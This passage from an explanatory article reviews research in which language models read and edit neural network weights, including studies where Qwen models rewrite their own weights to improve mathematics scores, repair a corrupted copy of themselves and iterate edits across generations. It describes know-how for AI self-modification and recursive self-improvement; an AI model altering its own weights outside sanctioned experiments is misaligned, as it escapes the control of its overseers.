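Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also gave seven other models 30 cases from ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. Fifteen of the cases depended on photographs the models couldn't see.

| Model | Passed overall | Passed with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 of 15 |
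| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 of 15 |

The three open-weight models passed at most 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original Astra, because some of its failures were probably bad luck and it didn't get a second attempt. It passed 59% of all the scored cases from the same ten tasks. Even so, its successor solved 16 of the 17 cases the original had failed, including repairs that no other model managed. Unseen data therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what a reader can do with weights, and conclusions about one model's failures may soon be outdated.

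All these networks are small. The largest learned one in WEBench has about 400,000 weights, so a language model with 27 billion is about 67,500 times as large. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks, some of which involve language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The agents tested could read small networks and write working control policies without running them. They couldn't yet patch language models or compress them without data, and they couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. On the 38 tasks that both attempted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.546.

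## Giving a language model its own weights

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues gave language models their own weights and asked the models to make themselves better at competition mathematics. The researchers call this process self-rewriting. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### How a session worked

Each model first answered 256 practice problems. The first message of the session told the model that the weights it was about to edit were its own. It also listed how many answers were right, how many ran out of tokens and how many of those ended in repetition. Working in turns, the model could run Python code up to 200 times to read or replace weights, and could make up to 20 requests to run the network. Fan and colleagues call each request a forward pass, but one request could cover hundreds of answers. A request could return activations on texts the model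 chose, or compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems.

The researchers blocked all training. They also blocked edits to the output layer and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix, which could act like a change of temperature.

The researchers supplied some of the strategy. They advised the model to look at its unfinished answers, find the components responsible and keep an edit only if it helped on other problems. They also gave it a function that replaces a matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, where u is a vector of length 1. This shrinks the part of the matrix's output that lies along u by a fraction α. If the matrix would output (4, 3), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the new output is (3.8, 3).

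### Results by size

The model of each size had one full session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy of itself. Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

| Model | Own weights | Damaged copy, accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | No edit | No edit |
| 4B | Withdrew its edits | 0% before and after |
| 9B | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
| 27B | Withdrew its edit | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

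When the 2B model worked on its own weights, about 90% of its code failed, and it wrote that it was a text model without weights it could edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In 17 tests, the edited version never solved a problem, while the unedited one solved 40% to 50%. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether an edit had made it worse.

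None of the four models improved its own weights in these sessions. The 27B model used only 7 of its 20 requests before time ran out because its tests were slow, so Fan and colleagues gave it another session with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. Its edit from that session raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

In eight more sessions, the model's chosen edit had to go through a final check on reserved practice problems. After seeing the result, the model decided whether to submit the edit. It submitted in three sessions and withdrew in five. In three of those five, every edit had failed the model's own tests, and in the other two the final check showed almost no gain.

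| Session | Edit | Gain on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3 in 7 layers | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Reverse and amplify one direction in the last layer's output | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 6.6 points |

The eight sessions differed only in their random seed. Each started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell from one session to the next, but three different gains would come in increasing order one time in six by chance. The 6.6-point gain itself is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001).

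The researchers also conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The repair task supports this, since all four models had the same tools and only the largest succeeded. The evidence from the models' own weights is weaker, because the smaller models never got the shorter answers or the final check that helped the 27B model. Still, tests that take less compute probably wouldn't help a model that doesn't use the results.

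### Finishing more answers

The original 27B model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the 490 problems. After session 8's edit, this fell to 26.1%. Only about a sixth of the unfinished answers had ended in a loop, including one that repeated the same sentence 549 times. The rest were too long.

Essentially the whole gain came from the model finishing more answers. The edit doesn't seem to have made it better at mathematics, since it got about 86% of its finished answers right both before and after. The same is true of session 2's edit.

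Most of the model's layers use linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. According to the model, raising the time-step bias makes this summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. For example, a layer that keeps 90% of its summary at each token has 35% left after ten tokens, while one that keeps 85% has 20% left. The higher score doesn't show this explanation is right, because session 2's edit changed a different part of the network and also reduced the number of unfinished answers.

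### Repairing a damaged copy

For the repair task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of a feedforward matrix in layer 30 of the 64-layer 27B model with random noise. The noise was 200 times as large as the usual variation in that matrix. They told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted. The undamaged model did all the reasoning, while the damaged copy supplied the weights, the activations and the answers.

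The table shows how the session went and where the information came from at each step.

| Turn | What happened | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 64 starting answers were wrong, and 30% ran out of tokens in loops | Trial runs |
| 12 | Activations grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to 225 in the last, so the model suspected the early layers | Activations |
| 14–19 | Edits based on this guess didn't help, or made things worse | Trial runs |
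| 23–24 | The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median and found an extreme outlier in layer 30 | Weights |
| 31 | Limiting weights to 5 times the median made more answers run out of tokens | Trial runs |
| 33 | The model raised the limit to 15 times the median and applied it to layer 30 and most of the first 11 layers | Weights and earlier trial runs |
| 35–42 | The copy began to solve problems, a further change made it worse, and the model undid that change and submitted the rest | Trial runs |

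The activations had pointed the model to the wrong layers, and reading the weights was the decisive step in finding the damaged matrix. The largest weight in that matrix was about 10 and the median about 0.007, a ratio of 1,397. No other matrix the model checked had a ratio above 162.

That made the fault easy to find. Noise a tenth as strong would have given a ratio of about 140, which wouldn't have stood out, but noise that weak didn't lower the model's accuracy when the researchers tried it. Even so, finding the fault required knowing what to look for. The 9B model's code printed a number showing that its damaged matrix varied about eight times as much as any other, but the model didn't mention it.

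The repair raised the copy's accuracy on 200 new problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to layer 30, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model had misdiagnosed the corruption as widespread, and its unnecessary changes to 19 other matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points.

The model had tested its repair only on text, but the repair also helped with images. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%, so the repaired copy reached 83% of the original's accuracy. This makes sense because the repair acts on the fault itself, which affected every task.

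The repair didn't recover what the eight rows had stored. The new values are random numbers that bear no resemblance to the originals. They are still about ten times as large overall, but are now small enough to do little harm. Nothing blocked access to files, so the model could have looked for the original weights on disk, but the researchers checked all the code from the repair sessions and found that it never did.

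### Editing itself without reading much

The 27B model relied much less on reading weights when it edited its own undamaged weights. Fan and colleagues describe the session that led to the gain of 1.1 points. The model compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, then tried to remove the difference from late layers, where it was largest. Tests showed that this made performance worse. It next tried layer 8, estimating the direction of the difference from 20 answers of each kind and removing 5% of that direction. This edit improved the results in all three tests. The model had used activations to find the direction and trial runs to choose the layer. It had to load the matrices to change them, but none of the main steps depended on working out what their weights meant.

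Session 8's edit added 0.5 to every time-step bias in 48 layers, regardless of the bias's existing value. A model could propose this edit from general knowledge of the architecture and then test whether it works. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warned that an edit can produce a gain like this one without the model understanding the weights.

In an earlier session, the model found that while it was stuck in a loop, its activations returned to almost the same state every 32 tokens. The researchers confirmed this. But the answer was repeating the same four sentences, so anyone could have found the loop by reading the text. The edit based on this finding helped on ten problems the model had picked but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew the edit.

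### Is this self-inspection?

The model inspects a copy of its own weights and can discover things about them that it didn't know, but the weights it runs on never change during a session. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, described the study as introducing a model that can adjust its own weights and so learn, which is accurate only if someone puts the edited copy into use afterwards.

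The model could also see very little of its weights directly, because each code run could print at most 10,000 characters. Even if it had used all 200 runs to print weights at four characters each, it would have seen only 500,000 of its 27 billion weights, or one in 54,000. It could examine the rest only through programs that compute summaries, such as the ratio of the largest weight to the median. Honnibal's distinction between reading raw numbers and writing programs to analyse them therefore applies here too.

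This procedure doesn't require the two models to be the same. Another model could use the same Python session, receive the same graded answers and request the same activations. In the repair task, the two models weren't quite the same. The task was more like a healthy physician treating a sick identical twin than a sick physician treating themself, the comparison Fan and colleagues make.

Singh and colleagues think shared coordinates help a model explain its own activations. Those coordinates don't help here either, because the model analysed its activations with code and read the results as text, so it had to interpret them as an outsider would.

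### Keeping the edits

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edited model write the next edit. They used Qwen3.8-27B, with similar tools and no training. In each generation, the current model wrote up to eight edits in separate sessions. The researchers scored each edit on 500 hidden problems, added the best one to the model's weights if it raised the score, and started the next generation with the resulting model.

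The first four generations raised accuracy on the hidden problems by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points, and the fifth brought no improvement. Picking the best of eight edits on the same problems favours edits that score well by chance. On 500 separate problems, accuracy rose less, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

Zhang and Li report no margin of error for this gain of 1.45 points. In Fan and colleagues' study, the margin was about 1.5 points with nearly as many problems and twice as many answers per problem, so the gain could be due to chance. The gain also doesn't show that editing made the model better at editing. One could test this by having the original and edited models each write edits for the same network.

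This is closer to the self-improving program behind the introspection threshold, because the weights the model reasons with change between generations. But the researchers supplied the tools, chose the test, merged the edits, and suggested a typical edit in their prompt.

### The missing control

Neither self-editing study tested whether a model has an advantage in editing its own weights, because every model in both studies edited only itself or a copy of itself.

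A suitable control would have two models, A and B, each edit both models' weights with the same tools and information. Suppose A raises its own accuracy by 6 points and B's by 5, while B raises A's by 4 and its own by 3. A beats B by 2 points on both models, so its lead on its own weights reflects better editing skill rather than self-knowledge. If being the same model helped, A's lead would be larger on A's weights than on B's.

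The experiment would need many sessions because results vary widely between sessions. In five of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, the model submitted no edit, and the edits from the other three produced gains of 0.5 to 6.6 points. Researchers could also tell some of the models that their own weights belong to another model, to see whether the label alone changes how they work.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Related results give little reason to expect a large advantage. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), several other frontier models have reproduced GPT-6 Astra's repair of loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and a conventional optimisation program found a comparable edit that changed far fewer weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) found that the model Zhang and Li used can also interpret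 the weights of a small game-playing network.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure. The procedure finds damaged matrices using the same ratio of the largest weight to the median, then caps the outliers at a multiple of the median. It can also adjust the time-step bias in 48 layers to shorten reasoning, much like session 8's edit. On a WeightBench task, the procedure scored 0.373 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.284.

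Yao knew of Fan and colleagues' results, so this doesn't show that a fixed procedure would have discovered the same edits. The 27B model had to work out which measurement would reveal the fault, but once someone knows the method, applying it requires neither self-knowledge nor a language model.
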